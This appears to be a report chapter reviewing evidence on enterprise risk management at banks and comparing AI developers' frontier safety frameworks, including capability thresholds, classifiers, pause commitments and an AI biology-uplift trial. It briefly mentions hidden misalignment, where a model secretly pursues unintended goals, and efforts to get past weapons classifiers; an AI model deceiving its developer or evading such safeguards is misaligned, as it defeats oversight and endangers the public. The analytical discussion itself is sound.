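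A wider search of annual reports and news can find companies that have enterprise risk management but no chief risk officer. Gao and colleagues gave a company one point each for a company-wide risk process, a chief risk officer and an independent risk committee on its board. One of their examples of a relevant disclosure is a list of executives in a 2013 US Steel report, which includes a chief risk officer. The list shows that somebody had the title, but not what he did. A company that practises enterprise risk management without mentioning it publicly will score zero.

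Mistakes like these usually make a useful practice look less useful than it is. Suppose enterprise risk management raises a company's value by 10%. Researchers count 20 companies as adopters, but five of them have only the title. They count 80 as non-adopters, but 24 of those have the practice and don't publicise it. The average gain is 7.5% in the first group and 3% in the second, so the researchers will see a gap of 4.5 percentage points, less than half the true effect. Mistakes can also exaggerate the effect. If investors pay more for companies that publish a lot of information, researchers who identify adopters by searching public documents will find that the practice looks valuable even if it does nothing.

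Surveys can gather information from inside a company, but executives then judge their own programmes, as in Paape and Speklé's work, and those who are proud of a programme may be more willing to answer. Ratings from an agency such as Standard & Poor's provide an outside opinion, but the analysts know how well a company has been doing and may think better of a successful company's risk management. The rating can also affect a company's value directly. When Standard & Poor's raised the credit rating of the insurer Munich Re in 2006, it cited the company's "robust enterprise risk management framework" as one reason. Lenders usually charge a company less after an upgrade, whether or not its framework ever prevents a loss.

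*The Combined Effect of Enterprise Risk Management and Diversification* reports that nearly all insurers have adopted enterprise risk management, partly because of regulators and rating agencies. Knowing whether an insurer has adopted it is therefore no longer very informative. Insurers still differ in the quality of their risk management, which is harder to measure than whether they have a risk officer.

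Bromiley and colleagues reviewed much of the same research as Gatzert and Martin in the same year, but concluded that it was impossible to say in general whether enterprise risk management works. Their reasons were that most studies had ignored the selection problem, the results were mixed, and companies meant different things by the practice. Three of the four reviewers were McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, so the conclusion also applied to their own study of ratings. The practice could still benefit some companies and waste money at others, in which case a board would learn little about its own programme from the average effect.

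Bromiley and colleagues' conclusion still applies to most of the later work in the table. Better measures of quality can help researchers distinguish companies that run a serious programme from those that have only created a job title. But companies that run a serious programme probably have good managers in other departments too, so better measurement may make the selection problem worse.

### Banks that had no choice

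A law can help with this problem. If Congress orders companies to adopt a practice, they can't have adopted it because they were unusually well managed. The Dodd-Frank Act required listed US banks with assets of at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. They had until 2015 to comply.

In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, in which outside events divide companies into groups much as a researcher might. An earlier version of the study, the working paper *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), describes the groups, using data from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 banks above the $10 billion line, the treated group was the 14 that had no risk committee when the president signed the law, and the control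 group was the 38 that already had one. The rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, including its stress tests and limits on trading, applied to both groups. If it affected both equally, comparing them should isolate the effect of the committee.

The main method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the typical daily movement in the treated banks' share prices falls from 3.0% before the law to 1.9% after they set up their committees. That looks like a success. But suppose it also falls from 3.2% to 2.0% at the control banks, where nothing changed on the committee front. The treated banks improved by 1.1 percentage points and the control banks by 1.2, so the committees appear to have achieved nothing. A simple comparison of before and after would have given them the credit for the end of the financial crisis. The researchers estimated this difference with a regression:

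Risk = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After) + other influences

"Treated" is 1 for banks that had to set up a committee and 0 for the others, and "After" is 1 for the years after the law. The coefficient β₃ is the extra change at the treated banks, and it should be negative if the committees reduced risk. The researchers left out the years between the law and each treated bank's compliance, because the law was already affecting the bank but the bank did not yet comply.

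In the 2019 version, risk fell sharply in both groups, and by slightly more at the control banks. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. This is doubtful because the control banks had become riskier than the treated banks during the financial crisis, so their risk had further to fall. That could have hidden a benefit from the new committees. The researchers therefore repeated the test without 2008 and 2009, and again found that the committees had no significant effect on share price volatility.

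They also used regression discontinuity, which compares companies on either side of a legal threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, but only the larger one needs a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion, but the researchers found no such drop. To get enough banks, they had to include those with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion, so the largest could be more than five times the size of the smallest. They couldn't use this method for chief risk officers because only three suitable banks were close to the $50 billion line.

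*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports the results of 120 versions of its tests. The versions used two methods and five measures of risk: the volatility of share prices, losses on the worst days, the expected chance of default, the use of derivatives and the share of bad loans. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

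These percentages correspond to about four, 17 and 100 tests. If neither committees nor officers had any effect, a conventional 5% test would still show lower risk about three times out of 120 by chance, so the four favourable results are very weak evidence that either reduces risk. Chance would not normally produce 17 unfavourable results in independent tests, but these tests reuse the same banks and many of the same figures, so one unusual bank could influence several of them. In the 2019 version, the evidence that chief risk officers increased risk came from only four treated banks.

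With 14 treated banks, the study could also miss a modest benefit from committees, though it is good evidence that compulsory committees do not make banks much safer. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from one researcher's university, suggests that the banks with most to gain may already have had committees and risk officers before the law. If so, the banks that the law forced to change were those least likely to benefit.

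The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in banks' statements to shareholders in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. The increase was no greater at the banks that the law forced to act, so the mandate doesn't explain it. The growth in risk language without a measurable fall in risk would still fit Power's account.

### Willing and unwilling committees

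Finance researchers writing in 2026 also argue that a large bank with complicated trades needs a risk committee because its directors rely on measures such as value at risk, which have no set rules like those for accounting and take time to check. A small bank that mainly lends to local firms can learn most of what it needs from its loan records, which the audit committee already examines. A separate risk committee would duplicate that work and might lead the other directors to pay less attention to risk. Consistent with this argument, the banks that had chosen to have a risk committee by 2006 were mostly larger, more complex and less well protected by capital.

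Congress had no evidence for the mandate in 2010, so the researchers looked for some in data from the financial crisis. Their sample included 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets, 24 of which had a risk committee in 2006. In 2007 and 2008, the banks with a committee had neither steadier share prices nor fewer bad loans than the others, after adjustments for size, complexity and other differences. Their return on assets was lower. The comparison used only 77 observations, so it too could have missed a moderate benefit.

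The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018 and separated those that set up a committee before 2010, presumably by choice, from those that did so in 2010 or later.

| Type of committee | What changed after the bank set it up |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Smaller losses on the worst days, but more volatile share prices and lower returns |
| Required by law | No significant change in risk or performance |
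| Voluntary, with more expert members | Fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken |
| Required by law, with more expert members | Larger loan losses, but higher profits |

Among the voluntary adopters, banks where half the committee's members were experts had bad loans lower by 0.25% of assets than banks whose committee had no experts. That is a large difference, since bad loans at banks with a committee averaged only 0.5% of assets in 2006. But the definition of an expert was broad. It covered anyone who had an MBA, had experience of another company's risk committee, or had been a finance chief or treasurer at another company. An MBA alone seems very unlikely to halve a bank's bad loans. A bank that looks for financially trained directors may also hire better loan officers, so the difference could reflect the kind of bank that appoints experts rather than the experts' work on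 the committee.

The distinction between willing and unwilling adopters matters for any organisation that plans to require the practice. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check whether a committee was separate from other committees, had an independent chair and met every quarter. The law also requires committee members to understand risk management, but the researchers couldn't assess that objectively. If a committee's usefulness depends on its members' expertise, outsiders can easily verify only the least important parts of the mandate.

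To learn what the committees do, the 2026 researchers used 2017 interviews with the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs said they questioned managers, advised the chief risk officer and often spoke to that officer without the chief executive. None who had set up a committee because of the law wanted to return its work to the audit committee. Across a slightly wider group of 19 financial firms, the committees spent an average of 54% of their meeting time on regulatory matters, so a committee added to think about unexpected dangers may spend much of its time preparing for inspections.

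The researchers conclude that these committees don't merely approve what managers propose. The interviews give some support for this, but the chairs were describing their own work and had agreed to take part. On a five-point scale where 1 meant never, they gave an average answer of 1.7 when asked how often they disagreed with managers on risk policy. This could mean that managers propose sensible policies, or that the committees rarely object. The researchers also had two AI language models classify the transcripts. On whether committees left enough time for new risks, one model classified 38% of the clear answers as yes and the other 75%, so it remains unclear from the interviews whether they did.

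### When the risk function is strong

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reached a more favourable conclusion in 2013. They built an index of the strength of risk management at US bank holding companies up to 2009. It combined six facts about each bank's risk officer and the board committee that oversaw risk, such as how much financial experience the committee's members had and how often they met. Banks with a higher index had smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market, fewer bad loans, and higher profits and share returns.

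This conflicts with the Dodd-Frank results less than it seems to. Ellul and Yerramilli used such broad definitions that every bank in their sample had a committee responsible for risk, and by 2008 every bank had a risk officer. They therefore couldn't test whether having a committee helps. They compared strong arrangements with weak ones, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks before and after they set up a formal committee, which a bank could do and still have weak arrangements.

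Other research on the crisis had similar findings. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 if their chief risk officer reported to the board. Having a risk committee made no difference. An officer who reports to the board can take bad news there directly, which gives the officer some protection from a chief executive who doesn't want to hear it.

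Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence on cause and effect is weaker than the Dodd-Frank study's. Cautious banks may both strengthen their risk department and avoid dangerous loans. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used changes in risk management at similar banks to predict changes at each bank, since a bank may copy its competitors for reasons unrelated to its own risks. But similar banks often face the same falling house prices or the same regulator. If these pressures made all the banks more careful at once, the method would still overstate the risk department's effect.

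### Whether good risk management should lower risk

Defenders can reply that these tests of volatility and bad loans measure the wrong thing. Banks make money by taking risks, and a bank that trusts its controls may reasonably lend more. Nocco and Stulz asked companies to take risks that pay enough to justify their cost, not to take as little risk as possible. On this view, a committee could do its job well even if the bank's share price became more volatile.

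Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks that hired chief risk officers between 1995 and 2010 went on to take more risk, judged by their use of derivatives. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who believe they have acted responsibly feel free to be less careful. But a rise in risk alone isn't enough to tell whether a bank has become less careful or has sensibly taken more risk because its controls are better.

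Returns can help distinguish them. The 2026 study used the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return on a bank's shares above that of a safe investment by the volatility of the shares. A bank whose shares earn an extra 6% with a volatility of 20% has a ratio of 0.30. Suppose the bank sets up a committee and takes more risk, so that volatility rises to 30%. If the extra return rises to 10%, the ratio rises to 0.33, and shareholders earn more for each unit of risk. If the extra return rises only to 7%, the ratio falls to 0.23, so the added risk wasn't worth taking even though the return is higher.

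If the defenders are right, the ratio should rise after a bank sets up a committee, even if volatility rises too. It rose significantly only at banks that had set up their committees voluntarily and put more experts on them. The large banks that already had committees in 2006 didn't have better ratios in the crisis, and the ratio didn't improve at banks that the law required to set up committees. The defenders' reply is therefore plausible only for voluntary committees with more experts, and even there the selection problem remains.

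Banks with voluntary committees did have smaller losses on their worst days and larger everyday movements. This fits Stulz's advice to guard mainly against rare, costly losses. But these banks also had lower returns, so the protection may have cost their shareholders money.

Congress wanted banks to be less likely to fail and harm others. But if good risk management can reasonably lead a bank to take more risk, as the reply implies, requiring it is an uncertain way to make the financial system safer. Shareholders can earn high returns from a risk whose worst consequences fall on depositors, taxpayers and other banks. Limits on borrowing would address that danger more directly.

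Defenders also need to say beforehand what results they expect. If they take lower risk as a sign that a committee is prudent and higher risk as a sign that it gives managers confidence, no result could count against the committee. Bromiley and colleagues make a related point about companies that value safety for its own sake. Risk management at such a company could succeed without raising returns, but it should then reduce the losses the company says it wants to avoid.

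### How far a committee stands for the whole practice

The Dodd-Frank studies give the strongest evidence on cause and effect, but they cover only a small part of enterprise risk management. They compare similar banks with and without a separate board committee to oversee the people who manage risk. The treated banks already had lending limits, auditors and supervisors, and in many of them the audit committee or the full board had presumably been watching risk. The law didn't create a risk register at banks that had none, test whether their risk scores were accurate or make them add up their exposures across departments.

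Nobody supervises the bed maker's risk management as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises a large bank's, so a first serious look at its suppliers might reveal more than another committee would at a bank. The purchasing director's question about where both suppliers buy their magnets could save the company tens of millions of dollars. The banking studies don't make that less likely, but they do give the company a reason to doubt that a new committee would ask the question if its members didn't understand purchasing.

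A law requiring the whole practice would allow a closer test, and the model law for US insurers is the nearest example. Researchers could compare insurers that built a programme because of the law with those that already had one, much as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did with banks. They would need to know what each insurer was doing before the law took effect, and they could learn more about this from yearly records of decisions than from a search for job titles.

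## What AI developers' safety frameworks take from risk management

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to publish risk management policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable models of the time). A framework sets out which severe risks the developer assesses, at what point it acts and what it then does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had one since 2023. The number of companies with a published framework rose to twelve after a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul in 2024.

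### From a list of dangers to a decision about release

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The frameworks differ in vocabulary and detail but share a basic procedure: the developer chooses a few severe risks, sets thresholds for them, tests each model against the thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

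Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks, and a model's ability to copy itself, in a second group for which it was still developing tests. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes the testing more rigorous, but it can keep a serious danger out of the tracked categories because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

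The developer then sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The others concern new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

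Such a level is hard to define, and Anthropic admits that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times (nine times nine). In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

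Next, the developer's staff and sometimes outside experts test whether the model can do the dangerous tasks, and whether users can get around its safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) and rewards for outsiders who find a way past them. Anthropic also guards the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

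Once the risks have been assessed, someone has to decide what to do with the model. At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed. They report their decision to the board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release. An internal advisory group may review these judgments, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives a similar role to its AGI Safety Council.

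### What became of the promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

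Version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it says, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. Those promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

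| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and | What it promises |
|---|---|
| it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good, as far as it can tell |
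| a competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

Neither promise covers the situation in the bottom row, which the policy doesn't list. A developer would also feel the most pressure to hurry in this situation. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic makes no promise to delay for the weapons thresholds, though it says it will keep or improve its current protections.

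The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version of the policy is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that it expected to break under competitive pressure would have been worth little, but with the old promise outsiders at least knew what would count as breaking it.

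In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. According to Nolan (2026), the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. OpenAI has also held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra. Outside the situations in the table, however, Anthropic decides for itself when to pause and when to resume.

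Earlier versions were also easier to check in smaller ways. The 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months, and a year later Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold, because the science of evaluation couldn't support such a precise figure. These changes may have been sensible, but they left auditors with fewer deadlines and no fixed buffer to check.

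In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite to a model that had neared the Critical level for cyberattacks. A developer learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, which is also when the developer has most to gain from moving it. A company that defines the entries in its risk register after a loss has the same problem.

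### The register and the framework compared

| Step | The hospital-bed maker's risk register | A frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Find the risks | Department heads list whatever might go wrong | The developer names a few severe risks in advance |
| Rate them | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | Whether a model has reached a capability threshold |
| Compare them with a limit | No single event should cost over $25 million | Usually words such as "acceptable" |
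| Respond | The owner chooses a response after scoring | The developer has said beforehand what a threshold requires |
| Assign responsibility | An owner for each risk | Usually one officer or group for all of them |
| Report | The highest scores go to the board every year | Evidence and reasoning go to senior managers, and often to the board and the public |

Both procedures involve assigning responsibility, sorting risks into tiers and reporting the worst to the board. The tiers share a weakness with risk matrices, where very different losses can fall in the same red cell. A model that has barely reached High gets the same label as one just short of Critical.

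A capability threshold also leaves out likelihood. It describes what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try or how often they would succeed. This would be like the bed maker recording that its warehouse contains flammable foam without estimating the chance of a fire. Developers can't calculate a rate from past cases, because nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes, but the bed maker also has to estimate risks it has never experienced.

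Anthropic says its risk reports quantify risk. In the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company describes severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as "very unlikely", and describes itself as "somewhat likely" to prevent some of the resulting harm. Outsiders could check the calibration of such claims only if each phrase stood for a range of probabilities. The experiment by Budescu and colleagues found that readers disagree widely about what such phrases mean, even when the phrases have official definitions.

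Anthropic's plans for its own work come closer to a forecast that someone could score. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding ways past Anthropic's weapons classifiers as all the participants in its public reward programme together. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and reported in October 2026 that it had. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison, and the forecast lacked only a percentage for that confidence. However, it concerned a safeguard rather than a risk, and Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

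Safety frameworks differ most usefully from ordinary risk registers in their conditional commitments, in which a developer says what it will do if a test gives a certain result. Outsiders can then hold the developer to what it said. The purchasing director chose a second supplier after scoring her risk at 16, but nobody could have said beforehand what that score required her to do. Conditional commitments aren't unique to AI, since the bank in Luttenton and colleagues' example also agreed on its response in advance. But safety frameworks are built around such commitments, which registers rarely require.

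### The proposal to borrow from older industries

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, complain that developers' policies generally ignore the existing literature and that no developer had properly stated how much risk it would accept. They propose to fill the gaps with methods from aviation and nuclear power.

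A developer would begin by setting a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then map the steps by which its system could cause that harm, using event trees and fault trees as nuclear engineers do. From this analysis it would derive key risk indicators, which are proxies for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and key control indicators, which are proxies for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests they block. When a risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the corresponding control indicator must reach a threshold of its own.

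Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance a year that its model enables a deadly attack. It estimates that ten groups a year will try, and that a model at its threshold would give each an extra 2% chance of success if it answered every question. Without safeguards, the model would enable 0.2 attacks a year on average. To meet the tolerance, the safeguards must stop 95% of the groups:

10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 attacks a year, or about a 1% chance

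If a later model adds 10% to each group's chance, the safeguards must stop 99% of them. A developer that can still stop only 95% would accept a risk of about 5% a year, so it has to hold the model back or openly raise its tolerance. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards) determine the third. They add that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice capability is the easiest of the three to adjust.

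This is an improvement on the word "acceptable", because an outsider can see which assumption to dispute. But if a hundred groups try instead of ten, the risk is ten times higher, and the developer has no good way to count the groups. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts questions such as which hacking task a model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. The teams that analysed the ammonia plant had far more information than such panels would, and their estimates still differed enormously.

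Campos and colleagues also want each risk to have an owner, the board to oversee senior managers, and independent auditors to challenge them. They think regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, because the public bears the risk. They recommend doing most of the risk modelling before the final training run, so that the tests at the end don't delay a release.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the frameworks with standards such as ISO 31000, its counterpart for AI, and a standard for medical devices. They find that the frameworks often leave out what the developer means by risk, why it set a threshold where it did, and how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. Most also include little about whether the people responsible have enough staff and money. The standards have gaps too. They rarely include stress-testing of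 a product by outsiders, as some frameworks do, and ISO 31000 doesn't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers turned the proposal into a marking scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from Campos and colleagues, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%.

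| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best competitor on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic got 75%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many promises, particularly those about serious steps like pausing development, contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

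Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that a document may not reflect what a company does, and that scoring involves judgment. The scores also depend on how the criteria are weighted. Nobody knows how much protection a risk officer provides compared with a better classifier, so a framework that scores 34% need not be twice as protective as one that scores 17%. The researchers published their reasons, so another team could score the same texts to test how reliable the scores are. This would be useful because Campos and Papadatos helped write both the benchmark and the assessment.

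A high score shows that a framework resembles good practice as SaferAI defines it, but not that the framework has prevented harm. Counting accidents at the twelve companies wouldn't show that either, because the same selection problem applies. The companies with the most capable models have the most dangerous products and may also write the fullest policies.

Some criteria have more evidence behind them than others. Governance is the easiest for companies to borrow from other industries, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant fall in risk at banks that had to set up a risk committee. The evidence is slightly better for numerical analysis, which Ittner and Michels linked to more accurate earnings forecasts, but even the best AI developers score poorly on it.

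Stelling and colleagues' best argument for their criteria is that if a commitment is too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept it, nobody can test whether keeping it helps. This argument doesn't require evidence that meeting the criteria prevents harm.

### What the law adds

Laws now give these frameworks some force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria.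 GovAI reports that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European approach imports more of the established norms, because the code specifies criteria for the framework's content. California's fine for breaking one's own rules may encourage vague wording, because a developer that promises to block 95% of dangerous requests is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Developers can also separate their voluntary policies from their legal ones. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents where they differ from its own policy, so breaking the voluntary policy may not break the legal one.

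Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. OpenAI has already agreed to independent assessments under a voluntary accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will look for weaknesses in the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended. That is close to validation in the researchers' sense, because it checks the measuring instrument.

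### Discipline, or an untested method

Supporters of established practice can point to benefits that don't depend on whether a score from 1 to 5 measures risk. If every developer stated its risk tolerance in the same terms, a regulator could compare them, and any company that loosened its limit would have to do so publicly. An officer with direct access to the board might also resist pressure to release a model early.

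Supporters claim too much when they treat long use as proof that a method works. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management standards as "validated through decades of application" in high-stakes sectors, but companies have also used risk matrices for decades. Aviation has much better evidence. US regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would fly a billion hours in about 33 years. Airlines can therefore gather evidence on whether they meet the limit. An AI developer could set a similar limit, but it has no comparable record, and its product changes every few months.

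Borrowed procedures can also distract from the danger itself, as Power warned about companies' audit trails. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outsiders must examine the reasoning in a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had followed every procedure in a year when its estimate of the risk was badly wrong.

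## Whether AI developers' frameworks rest on tested links to harm

A developer's estimate of risk assumes that a high score on a test shows a model has a dangerous ability outside the test, that this ability makes severe harm more likely, and that the developer's safeguards reduce that likelihood. If a high score doesn't reflect a real ability, or the ability rarely leads to harm, the developer restricts its model unnecessarily. If the safeguards don't work, the public is in danger even though the developer has followed its framework.

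Mistakes along the chain multiply. In the earlier example, ten groups a year attempted a deadly attack, the model gave each an extra 2% chance of success, and safeguards stopped 95% of them, which came to 0.01 attacks a year. Suppose the extra chance is really 6% and the safeguards stop only 85% of the groups:

10 × 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.09 attacks a year

The risk is nine times the developer's estimate, although neither mistake looks enormous by itself.

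### From a test score to a real ability

Developers measure many abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The leading models have outperformed experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But a model that answers an expert's written question correctly may still be little help to a beginner working in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had much the same background as the people described in Anthropic's weapons threshold.

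The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

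Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted its results in a companion survey. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the percentages they gave.

| Group | Forecast success rate | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 9 of 76 | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 21 of 77 | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

The participants with AI did no better than the others on this measure. The trial was also a small test of the forecasts. If the internet group's true success rate had been 12%, as forecast, the chance of five or fewer successes would have been about one in ten, so that forecast may have been reasonable. If the AI group's had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer would have been about one in a million, so the forecasters had clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI's help.

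So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, and if AI had tripled the odds, a 73% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share who finish with a conventional test, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

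Results on the individual tasks show some signs that AI helped. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

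After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.3 even though the AI group did slightly worse, because the model also uses evidence from the tasks that more people completed. These estimates are reasonable, but they deserve less weight than the comparison the researchers had registered in advance.

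Other findings from the trial may help explain why high scores didn't produce more successes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner may not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

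Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A real project would be harder because it would involve obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do, but a determined group might include someone with more skill. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. A developer therefore can't use the trial to show that a 2026 model is safe. The trial does show that a high benchmark score may greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner, and that experts can overestimate this help too.

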